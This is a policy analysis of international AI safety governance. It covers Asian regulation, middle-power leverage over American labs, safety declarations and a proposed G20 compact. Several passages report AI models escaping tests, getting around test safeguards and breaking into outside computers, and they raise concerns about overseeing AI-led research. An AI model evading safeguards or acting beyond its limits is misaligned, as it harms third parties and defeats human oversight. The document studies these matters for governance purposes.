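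Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, proposed a more modest form of cooperation, in which companies and governments would share more information about AI incidents. He said 25 organisations in nine countries had already reported on their practices under the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary G7 code for developers of advanced AI. He also said it was sometimes right to slow down or pause to test a system.

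Tallinn argued that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries, so it could govern AI if it felt enough pressure to act. That may be true of all those countries together, but they would have to want the same thing. A government worried about scams may want better filters and faster reporting, which would do little to stop a lab from training a more dangerous model.

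### India's guidelines and its safety institute

India's domestic policy follows the same broad approach. Its 2025 AI governance guidelines recommend that a person approve any critical action an AI system would otherwise take by itself, and that testers check whether people can control the system. According to Schwab and colleagues, the government also proposed a national database for reporting AI incidents without threat of punishment. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India recommended leniency toward financial companies that report problems promptly.

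This is reasonable because companies report more when they do not expect a fine, and India's computer emergency team already asks for reports of cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI, within six hours. But a frontier developer can hide a failure without breaking any of these recommendations.

Only one of the nine Indian documents in the study is binding. It applies to online intermediaries such as social networks, which can lose legal protection for content their users post. None of the documents legally requires a model developer to test its model or report an accident.

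India's safety institute, like those of Singapore and South Korea, has no enforcement powers. It is outside the international network, but an official from India's IT ministry contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

### The three countries among twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues compared rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in the twenty jurisdictions. They found 382 provisions, of which only 22 per cent were legally binding. Half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. Most provisions on evaluation make organisations responsible for testing their own systems.

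| | Singapore | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents | 13 | 5 | 9 |
| Binding documents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Provisions in the four areas | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Binding duty on developers to assess their models' risks | No | Yes | No |

Of the three countries, South Korea has the fewest documents but the strongest law. It and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the study that base a duty on a property of the model, such as the computation used to train it. Elsewhere, duties usually depend on who uses the AI or for what purpose, much as Britain regulates AI at the point of use.

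Singapore and India both publish methods and let companies decide whether to apply them. Schwab and colleagues reject the idea that Asian governments are converging on a shared model. They find that South Korea's approach differs as much from Singapore's voluntary tools as it does from the EU's approach.

The study covers what official documents require but not how companies respond, and this gap could matter in Asia. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, even when it has no legal force. Singaporean companies may also follow guidance closely, but the study has no similar interview to support this. The researchers also relied on machine-assisted translation for the South Korean texts, although they asked outside experts to check their findings.

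### A wider coalition with other priorities

Of the three countries, Singapore has the strongest case as a place to work. Its meetings include Chinese companies and state researchers who are absent from the network of institutes, and the meetings continued after the US government lost interest in leading such work. If Washington and Beijing ever negotiate limits on AI, they will need experts on both sides who use the same terms and know which claims they can check. Singapore can prepare for such talks without permission from either government, though it cannot commit American developers to restraint.

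The case against seeking safety cooperation in these countries is that all three governments mainly want more AI. South Korea's spending plans show this, and one of its officials said the Act was not meant to stop AI development through regulation. Singapore's researchers present safety partly as a way to persuade businesses to use AI agents. Developing countries also have good reasons to want access to a technology that could improve their health services and schools.

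A government that wants economic growth can still be a good partner on safety. A hospital will not buy an agent that deletes records, so a country that wants hospitals to use agents has a reason to test them. Growth and safety align when customers can see the fault and refuse to pay, but not when a model that works well for its customers could help someone else build a weapon, or when a model causes trouble inside a laboratory before anyone can buy it. A US regulator would have the greatest advantage in those last two cases.

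Of the three countries, only South Korea has a law that could cover some of those cases. The ministry can apply it to a foreign developer once the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest, but must first decide that at least one model meets all three conditions.

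## Whether middle powers have leverage over American developers

South Korea can suspend a foreign AI service on its territory, but the developer can keep offering it everywhere else. Some safety advocates think middle powers could achieve much more together, because American developers depend on machines, materials, sites and customers in other countries.

Leverage is the ability to change what a developer or the US government does by penalizing it or withholding a benefit. Advice can change a developer's behavior without leverage. OpenAI fixed the faults that AISI found in GPT-5, although AISI could not have punished it for refusing. A country can also protect itself by repairing its hospitals' software, which makes it safer whatever American companies do but does not change how those companies build their models.

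The argument that middle powers have leverage rests on four premises:

1. They hold things that frontier developers need.
2. They can withhold those things together, and keep doing so under American pressure.
3. Doing so would change how companies develop frontier models.
4. The result would be safer.

Few people dispute that developers need things from abroad. The other three premises are much harder to support.

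### Chip-making equipment and materials

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and that a shortage of one can stop production. A few South Korean and American firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).

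In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan looked for evidence that ASML had given the Dutch government power over Washington. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at AISI, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The US wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML selling some of its older but still advanced machines to China. The Dutch had good reason to resist, and for a while they seemed to succeed. They licensed shipments into early 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

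The Dutch imposed the export controls in the end. In October 2023 the US government also claimed authority over exports of some less advanced ASML machines. It could have used a stronger rule from the start, because ASML depends on American technology, including a light source made in San Diego. One former official called that rule a "pistol on the table". None of the former US officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had held them back. Their main reason for restraint was President Biden's commitment to alliances.

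Officials on the stronger side may prefer to remember events this way, and the Dutch were acting alone. The case is still discouraging, because ASML is about as strong an asset as a middle power could have, and an administration that cared less about allies would have had less reason to hold back. Dylan concludes that a country has leverage only if it holds an asset the stronger power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the stronger power in a dispute, and can survive retaliation in areas such as finance and defence. With ASML, the Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition.

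Middle powers might have more leverage as a coalition. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes one that would pool ASML, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. The members would have more ways to respond if Washington retaliated, though guywj accepts that Washington could target them one at a time.

The coalition would also have to decide whom to cut off. Boekestijn (2026), in the Dutch commentary *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, proposes denying ASML machines to the US unless Europe gets access to the best American models. But Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, has most of them made in Taiwan by TSMC. A ban on deliveries to the US would not affect that supply, so the coalition would need Taiwan to join, but Taiwan relies on American support against China. Chips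 already in data centres would also keep working. Withholding photoresists or ASML's maintenance engineers would hurt sooner than refusing new machines, but it would also hurt everyone else who buys electronics.

So far, governments have moved closer to Washington on chips. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, in June 2026. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported this on 24 June, while foreigners were still cut off from Fable 5. The EU joined within days, and Japan and South Korea were already members, according to Brookings. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but a plan to withhold chip equipment from American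 companies would conflict with Washington's expectations.

### Data-centre sites and energy

A government can also offer a developer land, power and quick permission to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the US, a one-year delay would cost about $550 million of the centre's roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, at $441 million. Speed is therefore the most valuable thing a host can offer, and most middle powers are slow:

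| Country | Typical months from approval to running chips |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

A developer that chose Germany over the US would wait 18 months longer. At the American cost of delay, that comes to:

$550 million × 18 ÷ 12 = $825 million

The US hosts about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, and the EU hosts less than 5 per cent. Most middle powers therefore have little to withhold. Finland and Canada are better placed because, in the model, both would overtake the US if American projects took a year longer.

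Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more hopeful. They compare hosting data centres with membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of global supply could do real damage if a government could credibly threaten to take it offline. The EU has a share of that size, but its own businesses use those data centres, so a threat to switch them off would be hard to believe.

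Host countries have a better opportunity to set conditions before construction starts. A government could approve a site quickly if the developer promised government testers early access to new models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks, Anton Leicht suggested a similar trade for commercial access, with any model sold in the US also sold in the host country. Companies with expensive buildings abroad would then have a reason to lobby Washington on behalf of their hosts. This is probably the most realistic form of leverage, though every added condition gives the developer a reason to build in the Emirates instead.

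### Customers and researchers

Developers want foreign revenue, and data-centre profits are sensitive to demand. In the Carnegie model, a 5 per cent rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a centre's value, more than it would gain from being built in the Emirates instead of the US. A large group of customers could therefore matter a great deal to a developer.

Governments would find it hard to keep customers away from American models. A company that gives up the best model may fall behind its competitors, and if customers do leave, developers may sell their scarce computing power to others. The Fable 5 recall affected customers' thinking more than any boycott. Fortune (2026) wrote that it forced them to recognise the risk of relying on American models for anything essential. Developers now have a commercial reason to prove they are dependable, but customers who fear losing access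 are unlikely to give it up as a first step.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that countries negotiate as a bloc and appeal to developers' interest in keeping customers' trust and avoiding widespread disruption. Such appeals could persuade developers to share threat information or expand access for defenders, but seem less likely to persuade them to cancel a model.

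Researchers are even harder to withhold, because they choose where to work and governments can only try to attract them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. This decline helps other countries keep people, but it does not remove the experts already working in American laboratories.

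### Neutral monitoring

Middle powers could offer to check whether the US and China were keeping an agreement to limit AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies two obstacles to such an agreement: whether anyone could verify it, and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. Countries in the chip supply chain could help with verification. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that when new chips come from only a few places, they are easier to track and fewer factories need watching. But the tools for telling whether chips are training a model or running one are still prototypes, and they would have to withstand attacks by governments.

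Monitoring would be useful once the two powers wanted an agreement. Until then, a country would gain no leverage by refusing to monitor them, because they would not want monitoring. A neutral monitor also needs both sides' trust, which it could lose by joining a coalition that threatened one of them.

Boekestijn wants Europe to build its own AI chip factories, which would make it less dependent on the US. But *The Closing Window* treats the current concentration of chip-making as an advantage for governments that may one day want to restrain AI, because more factories would be harder to monitor.

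### Bargaining for access or for safety

Most of these proposals would use leverage to secure access to American AI, not to make it safer. guywj and Boekestijn both want to bargain for frontier models. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers trade chips, data-centre sites and diplomatic support for guaranteed access. It also suggests that they be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if Washington refuses.

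A government can ask for both access and safety, but it will usually have to choose which one to risk a trade war over. After June 2026, access was the more obvious choice. If a coalition won access, Europeans would get dangerous models on the same day as Americans, but the models themselves would not have to change. Selling more equipment to China could even speed up the AI race.

Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the benefits of stronger middle powers. The drawbacks it lists include a greater risk of war and more competitors racing to build dangerous technology. Leverage makes AI safer only if the governments that have it put safety ahead of their other goals.

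### Collective pressure to prevent superintelligence

ControlAI and Conjecture, a safety-focused London AI company, have published the most ambitious plan to use leverage for safety. They want middle powers to prevent anyone, including the US and China, from building superintelligence. They argue that whoever first automates AI research would gain a lead that could only grow, so rivals could not rely on the stable deterrence that nuclear weapons allow.

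Members of their coalition would sign a binding treaty with red lines for dangerous research and an agreed penalty for crossing each one. The pressure would increase in steps:

1. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. If a country continues dangerous research, members impose sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation.
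3. In extreme cases, members treat the research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

Because the coalition's members act together, the target cannot easily punish only one of them. The coalition would press countries to accept a separate system of limits and inspections, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. That agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. As the coalition grew, countries outside it would be at a greater disadvantage, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

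The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the economic test. But they have only about 760 million people, and the treaty would require more than 1.6 billion. The coalition would almost certainly need India or several other large developing countries, which mostly want more AI.

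Each member would also have a strong incentive to leave. Washington could offer one country cheap access to models and threaten another's security guarantees. Supporters have suggested very heavy penalties for defecting members, but these might discourage countries from joining. According to a Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues review, meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The break-ins of July 2026 affected organisations outside the laboratories but did too little damage to produce anything like this coalition.

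One advantage of the plan is that it directly targets what happens inside a laboratory, where European and British powers are weakest. It also takes the argument for leverage to its logical conclusion, since a company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept very large temporary losses. But a right to attack laboratories in self-defence could lead to war if a country misread someone's research. For the result to be safer, the coalition would need accurate inspections and support from governments willing to risk their alliance with the US.

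### A joint frontier model

Middle powers could also build a frontier model themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin School with contributors including Yoshua Bengio, argues that countries which cannot do this alone could do it together. It argues that the partnership could preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more weight in global AI governance, and cites Airbus and CERN as precedents.

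Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of global AI computing at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They think that Europe and its partners could probably produce frontier models within a few years using existing, planned and achievable capacity, though keeping up would take much more investment. Most training data is already public, and these countries could pool specialised data. Abecassis and colleagues also see an unmet demand for reliable AI in industries that need to control their tools.

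Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 reportedly come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China. This shows that the US relies heavily on people born elsewhere, but not all 87 could necessarily be persuaded to join a new developer, because some left their home country long ago and may not want to return. Citation counts also favor people with years of published research, while a new developer would need people who have recently trained frontier models.

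Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated what such a project would cost over four years. He wrote it just after the Fable 5 recall and warned that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off, though probably of the right order of magnitude:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to maintain public support | $80 billion |
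| Staff, including buying out their shares in American companies | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing AI companies such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Rented computing until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The total, roughly $500 billion, is far more than middle powers have committed, but less than the $700 billion or more that five American companies expected to invest in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. In July the EU opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private investment. A Japanese project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, under 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's estimate.

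Nearly all the chips would have to come from Nvidia, so Washington could stop the project. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the coalition would cut off supplies of chip equipment and materials only if the US blocked its purchases. This threat is more believable than most because Washington would only have to keep allowing sales, and Nvidia would lobby for the coalition. But he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lose much of its control over the supply of wafers, photoresists and memory.

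Leicht doesn't expect the project to happen. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper alternative, a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier that would keep the market competitive. Leicht thinks second-best models would not be enough if Washington withheld the best ones, and that countries could buy American models if it didn't. This objection is too strict, because an older model could keep a hospital running during another recall. But an open model would protect countries without giving them leverage over American developers, and anyone could remove its safeguards.

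A successful joint project would give its members legal authority over one frontier developer, including the power to inspect its laboratory and stop a release, but no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also add a competitor under great pressure to catch up, which makes it a poor way to slow the AI race.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In January 2026, before the recall, Leicht argued that safety organisations should stop trying to influence American developers from abroad.

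He thinks outside pressure no longer works. Rules aimed at foreign companies succeed when officials can write them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice, as was possible with European data protection law. But AI is now a prominent issue, and Washington watches for foreign rules that affect American companies. A developer that finds a European demand too burdensome can ask the US government for help. He expects a future Democratic administration to be unenthusiastic about European regulation too. He calls the ControlAI and Conjecture paper "admirably honest" about what real pressure would take, and regards its account as proof that such pressure is not feasible.

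Events since then have partly supported him. The White House made AISI wait for new models, and countries joined Pax Silica instead of a coalition against Washington. Against his view, the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act on schedule, though it has not yet demanded anything burdensome of an American developer. Washington also reversed its policy on AISI after British lobbying, but this was a case of persuasion rather than leverage.

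He also claims that the attempt does harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation, and public plans to constrain the US through foreign laws make any treaty harder to agree. Advocates outside the US seem to be asking their own governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Many were also reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

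The accusation of European-style regulation has a receptive audience, as the R Street Institute's praise for Vance showed. But Leicht gives no example of an American bill that failed because of it, and he concedes that the worst damage has not yet spread. ControlAI's plan for economic isolation did not stop it from briefing more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, though politicians may listen without agreeing.

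The claim about national interest has weakened. In July, models escaped from tests and attacked unrelated organisations, so a government can reasonably see an unsafe laboratory abroad as a threat to its own citizens. Leicht had noted that nobody had had much success presenting extinction risk as a national priority. In November, Britain's prime minister called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, but he has not said what Britain would give up to get one.

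Finally, Leicht thinks the effort would achieve more elsewhere. He wants safety organisations to help middle powers with problems they can solve:

- **Misuse.** Criminals may target rich countries that are slow to adopt defences. Europe's rearmament is a chance to pay for better ones.
- **Lost income.** If American AI replaces local workers, their government cannot easily tax the profits to support them.
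- **Instability.** The uneven spread of AI may set off conflicts, and countries that feel threatened may try to halt its development by withholding chip supplies.
- **National strategy.** Few governments have advisers who understand how quickly AI could change their economies.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is sensible advice for many ministries, and resilience helps even if every attempt at leverage fails. But better defences against criminals do little about a model that escapes human control inside an American company. Leicht would answer that nobody in London or Brussels can fix that problem anyway.

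His alternative also depends on American goodwill. By October he was recommending that Europe combine its industrial strengths with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replied that this would lead to further capture by American companies. The June recall partly supports her objection, because the more a country's factories rely on an American model, the more the country loses when Washington switches the model off.

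The choice is also less stark than Leicht suggests. Skilled people are scarce, so organisations have to set priorities, but some work serves both purposes. British companies learned from AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview how urgently they needed to improve their defences, and the same AISI staff can find faults for a developer to fix. Leicht's criticism applies much more to plans for embargoes than to testing. Leicht himself thinks countries that first became stronger might later influence how others develop AI.

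### How the answer changes with the American lead

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue that the best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. They combine these two factors into four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Washington has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and countries with a place in the supply chain may need to use that position to keep their access. The US gave a preview of this in June 2026, when it cut off foreigners less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think control of a chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario, especially those in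 which AI most threatens middle powers.

Whether the US lets companies sell access abroad changes what countries would do with that control:

| | Access sold abroad | Access withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Large American lead** | Governments have much to lose from a dispute, so few will threaten one over safety | Threats over chips become more likely, but mainly to regain access |
| **Small American lead** | Customers can switch supplier, so they can demand more reliable products | Countries turn to other models, including open ones with removable safeguards |

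When American developers have a large lead, a coalition of middle powers is most valuable to its members, but Washington also has the most to offer any member that defects. As that lead narrows, customers have more choice, but dangerous abilities spread to developers that no American or European regulator may be able to reach. Pressure for safety is most likely to work while countries still have something developers need and do not yet fear losing access.

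That period may be short. AISI found that open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If those abilities double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best closed models are ahead by a factor of:

2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

If progress speeds up, a delay of the same length will mean a larger gap in ability. Leicht thinks a joint project might need two years to release a frontier model, and a treaty could easily take longer. Conditions on new data centres are much less ambitious, but a government could negotiate them with a single company before the next model comes out.

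## Agreements among governments without US leadership

Middle powers can also try to reach agreements on AI safety without threatening anyone. They proposed or signed several in 2026, and politicians tended to describe them all in much the same language. The agreements take three forms, which differ in how much they need the US:

- **A declaration** states a principle or asks others to act. Any group of governments can sign one.
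- **A coalition of the willing** does something itself, such as sharing test results or reporting incidents, without waiting for every country to join. It can work without the US as long as its members control whatever they contribute.
- **An agreement with verification** limits what developers may do and lets outsiders check that they comply. Without the US it would leave out most of the laboratories that inspectors would need to see.

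By early December 2026 governments had produced many declarations on frontier AI and the beginnings of a coalition, but no agreement with verification.

### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7 brings together the US, Japan, Canada and the four largest economies in western Europe. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima process, which led to the Hiroshima code of conduct. The code recommends, for example, that developers test whether a model can copy itself. American influence was still strong. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said the code drew heavily on promises that companies had already made to the White House.

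Two years later, at their summit in Alberta, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". It focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. Kraus considers the Trump administration the most important cause of this change but not the only one. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. France wanted European companies such as Mistral to be able to compete.

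France hosted the next summit, at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders. At the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against the risks of AI, according to a CNBC report cited in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The US government had restricted Anthropic's models only days earlier, and Fable 5 was off the market at the time.

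Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the US could lead such a coalition, but the summit did not create one. The leaders discussed supply chains and sharing incident reports, and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Brookings notes that ministers had updated the Hiroshima reporting scheme in May, but the leaders did not mention the process in their texts. The US showed what kind of coalition it preferred a week later, when it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative.

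At a meeting in Ottawa in the same week as the G7 summit, AI policy specialists discussed whether middle powers could set safety rules themselves. One adviser said that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause in AI development, and that Canada needed a coalition for such a call to have any effect. Another participant had heard from staff at American laboratories who distrusted their own government and wanted middle powers to step in. These remarks were anonymous and second-hand, so they are weak evidence of how common that view is.

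### The red lines call and the new UN bodies

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations' annual meeting of world leaders. Over 70 organisations supported it, and The Future Society and the French centre CeSIA helped to organise it. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. They suggested banning, among other things, the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission.

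The call set a deadline for a demand that governments had left vague, but its signatories could not bind anyone. Days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

The UN had meanwhile created two bodies with more modest tasks. The first is a scientific panel of 40 members from all regions, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In February 2026 the US was one of only two countries to vote against appointing its members. In its first report, in July, the panel found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations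 because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 member states. The US took part in its first session, in Geneva in July, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. The dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

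Besides American reluctance, differing priorities were an obstacle. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers received before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If the US had stayed away altogether, the remaining governments would still have had to settle that difference.

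### What the US and China told the Security Council

The leaders of Norway and Finland tried a more direct approach. On 21 September 2026 they published President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and from Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and broken into real computers. The signatories made three requests:

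1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross thresholds of capability.

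The request to companies is oddly worded, because only a government can make testing mandatory. The proposed institution is more ambitious, but the signatories promised only to "explore" it. It would revive the thresholds that ministers had hoped to settle after the Seoul summit, and make somebody responsible for responding when a model crossed one.

Two days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for international safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed that the companies could not be left to prevent a disaster on their own.

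Kratsios again refused, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new "global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, raised a different objection, warning against cliques that force countries to take sides. He urged governments to promote open-source models.

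China is building an international body of its own, so it does not oppose such bodies in principle. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a discussion that Brookings helped run pointed out that the organization had no Western members, and thought it offered few clear commitments. An allied coalition would therefore have to persuade the US to accept any new body, and China to accept one it had not designed.

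The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Nordic call but wanted governments to do more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, until research shows how to do it safely. He also wanted countries to pay for technology to verify how computer hardware is used, which a later deal between the US and China would need.

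### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. Governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the resulting declaration. Google, Meta, the US and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

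Macron had moved a long way since his 2025 summit, whose closing statement contained nothing on thresholds for severe risk. The new text names loss of control as a danger and includes several practical promises:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format, and create a shared public repository.
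- Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers.
- Developers will maintain ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

The shutdown promise matters because it covers models inside the laboratory, where European and British law is weakest. But nobody outside the company has the right to check that the mechanism works or order its use. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it could not be enforced. Other safety organisations were more supportive. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Bengio's new organisation, LawZero, among the signatories.

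In one passage, governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give companies "legal certainty". This could help safety if it leads to clear liability for developers, or hurt it if it leads to a cap on what they owe. Brakel had warned in September against any liability shield for AI companies.

The declaration remained open to new signatures. The first lists had six countries, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, has nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities, though it does not say who would verify what.

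Comparing the first signatories of the September call with the Dutch list shows how far the allies were from forming a single group:

| | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Britain | Not on the list | Signed |
| France | Not on the list | Signed |
| Japan | Not on the list | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Not on the list |
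| European Commission | Signed | Not on the list |
| US and China | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists. Other countries may be missing from one more because of timing or rivalry between hosts than because of disagreement, since the requests in the two texts are similar. Even so, the European Commission, the only allied body with legal power over frontier models, is missing from the declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

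### Britain's plan for a coalition

In April 2026, soon after AISI's Mythos evaluation, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall announced that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the US, Reuters reported.

The April plan proposed a coalition of the willing, to which Britain could contribute AISI's methods, staff and access to unreleased models. The access was the most valuable contribution, but it depended on the US, which the coalition was supposed to manage without. This became clear in September, when the White House asked developers to make AISI wait. The plan also produced no joint text with all three of the partners Kendall named, and by November the British government was aiming for a larger agreement that would include the US and China.

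#### What AISI told the prime minister

The immediate reason was a letter dated 29 November from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They warned about the limits of current safety techniques. They also thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

Their main new concern was how much AI companies now use AI to build its successors. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises the letter's figures:

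- OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directs, on average, almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day the researcher works. At the start of the year the figure was half a day.
- The agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's research tasks that last several hours without human help.
- Anthropic reported that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development, with people only supervising. In February the share was below 1 per cent.
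- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for people to check everything they do.
- METR, the American evaluator, estimated from internal company data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

The first figure is a twelvefold increase within a year, but it measures how long agents work, not how much useful research they produce. Companies also supplied most of the numbers, and may define "leading" a project generously. METR's estimate is more informative because it concerns the speed of progress itself, though METR also depends on what the companies show it.

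The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, is more cautious. It explains that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down or speed up. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, had not happened. The institute worries that faster research could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards, and that each generation of AI would have more influence over the next.

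This evidence matters for international agreements because the work that is hardest for allied governments to inspect may be speeding up faster than diplomats can negotiate.

#### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims:

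- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

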